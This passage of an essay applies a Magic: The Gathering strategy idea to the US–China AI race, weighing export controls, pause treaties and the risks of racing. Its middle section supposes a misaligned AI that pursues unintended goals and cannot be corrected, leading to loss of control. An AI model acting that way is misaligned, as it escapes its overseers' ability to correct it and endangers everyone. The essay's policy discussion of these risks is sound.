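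If the United States does have the beatdown role, it can play it by building faster or by slowing China down. Alexander's figures suggest that slowing China down matters far more than the much-debated safety rules. He estimates that the safety laws under discussion would add 1% to 2% to the cost of training a model, which would reduce a tenfold advantage to about 9.8-fold. He also cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, for the compute each country would add in 2026. Without smuggling, America would add 31 times as much as China. Smuggling at the usual rate would cut that to ten times, and open sales of advanced chips would cut it to about twice.

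Export controls therefore work something like a Delver deck's counterspells, which protect an early attack. But the comparison adds nothing to the case for export controls, which depends entirely on the figures.

A treaty to stop building AI would also affect the two sides unequally. Alexander points out that America is mostly building AI while China is mostly developing chips. If both stopped training models, China could keep developing chips and end the pause in a better position than it started in. He says a fair treaty would have to wait five to ten years, restrict Chinese chip development, or compensate the United States in some other way. In a contest with one winner, this imbalance would give Americans a strong reason to refuse a pause.

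### When both sides can lose

A game of Magic has only one loser, but the United States and China could both lose to a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its makers did not intend and cannot correct. Mowshowitz writes that "the AIs win the future" if America wins simply by going as fast as possible.

Some invented numbers show how this changes the advice. Suppose the United States has a 60% chance of reaching superintelligence first if it is careful and an 80% chance if it hurries. Suppose also that whichever country gets there first has a 20% chance of losing control of its AI if the United States is careful, and a 50% chance if the United States hurries and China has to keep up. The chance that the United States gets there first and keeps control is then 48% (0.6 × 0.8) if it is careful and 40% (0.8 × 0.5) if it hurries. Hurrying makes the United States more likely to beat China but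 less likely to end up with a superintelligence it controls, and it raises the chance that both countries lose from 20% to 50%.

If hurrying raised the danger only to 40%, the two policies would be equally good for a purely selfish America, and at any lower figure it should hurry. An American who would rather see China succeed than everyone lose should give up hurrying at a lower level of danger. Flores's three questions don't cover this preference because a game of Magic has no outcome that both players consider worse than losing.

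Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, makes a similar point in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026). She argues that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish country. The companies say they are racing and act like it, but this doesn't settle whether the first to arrive will benefit.

Safety and speed may not conflict yet. Mowshowitz thinks more work on safety and security, at anything like current levels, would help the United States compete, because people won't use AI they can't trust. He wants enough investment in safety that "going safer would also mean going slower", and complains that the country is nowhere near that point. Alexander's estimate of 1% to 2% supports him. If they are right, a country can do much more safety work before it has to choose between the roles.

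People who fear misaligned AI still disagree about whether America should restrict China's access to chips. Thane Ruthenis, another commenter on Mowshowitz's post, welcomes American mistakes that slow AI development, whether everywhere or only in America, and would rather have three more years before human-level AI than rely on American companies to be more careful. Ruthenis concedes that keeping chips in Western hands would make it easier to enforce a ban on dangerous research later, but would still trade that for the extra years. After the United States partly lifted its chip controls on China, alesziegler asked in *alesziegler's quick takes* whether this was bad for humanity, and found the arguments for that view unconvincing, including a post by Mowshowitz against selling China Nvidia's H200 chip. Whether the sales were bad for America is a separate question. An American could treat the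 two questions as the same only in a contest with one winner and no shared disaster.

By 2026 Mowshowitz was discussing how to pace the most advanced AI work. In an interview with The Cognitive Revolution, he described letting the laboratories coordinate on safety and then opening the same channels to China. Neither of Flores's roles fits this plan, since both players would be slowing down for the same reason.

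### Racing as the cause of a rival

The pseudonymous writer Gwern doubts that China was, like an opponent in Magic, set on winning whatever the other side did. *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's Fast Follower strategy* (Larks, 2024) reproduces a thread in which Gwern discusses remarks by Steve Hsu, a commentator who had long predicted that China would overtake the West in science but was now describing a "mafia"-like scientific culture there. Gwern concludes that China mostly follows, and that Americans who race to beat it may create the competitor they fear.

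If so, an American slowdown would slow China too, because a country that copies the leader can go only about as fast as the leader produces things to copy. Nothing in Flores's essay works this way. Tran did not slow the Sligh deck down by holding back. An American sprint would give China better models to copy and a reason to do more than copy, so the United States, as the beatdown player, would turn a patient opponent into a second beatdown player.

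The evidence on whether China only follows is mixed. Ruthenis sees the Chinese company DeepSeek as confirmation that it does, because its well-known 2025 reasoning model was an efficient version of something OpenAI had already done. In the same thread, sanxiyn replied that DeepSeek's underlying model design was innovative, and that its founder had set out to overcome China's reluctance to innovate. The argument continued in *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?*, where a commenter agreed that people had wrongly thought Chinese AI too far behind to matter, but said it was still only a theory that a Western slowdown would fail because China would not join it. China's ability to catch up shows that it can compete, but not what it would have done if nobody had raced.

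Export controls raise the same difficulty. Alexander reports that China sped up its own chip development after the United States cut off supplies in 2023. He doubts that selling chips again would reverse this, because China wanted industrial independence long before then and has repeatedly taken foreign technology and then made its own. This history is a good reason to think the controls didn't create China's ambition, though they may have made it more urgent.

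American companies have had commercial reasons to describe China as a determined rival. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts how Alexandr Wang, then of the data company Scale AI, told a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Alex Karp of Palantir, which supplies AI to armed forces, said that either "we" or America's adversaries would own the technology. Both companies won large defense contracts in the same period, though their warnings might still have been correct.

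Gwern's other objection would stand even if China had been racing all along. In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, Gwern supposes that America gets human-level AI a year or two before China and asks what America would do next. It could sabotage Chinese laboratories by hacking, seek approval for air strikes, license the technology to China, or grow rapidly for a year until China has its own systems. The United States was in this position in 1945, when it had the atomic bomb and the Soviet Union had strong reason to get one. John von Neumann's proposal to bomb Moscow at once might have preserved the monopoly, but the United States was never going to do it.

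Flores's attacker doesn't have this problem, because an opponent at zero life is out of the game. Alvin Graylin makes a related criticism of American policy in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, questioning the assumption that whoever finishes first gains a permanent advantage. A believer in sudden superintelligence can reply that the new AI would find a way to defeat the rival for good. Gwern does not accept this as a plan, because if the only methods that would work are ones the government is unwilling to use, a smarter adviser will recommend the same methods again.
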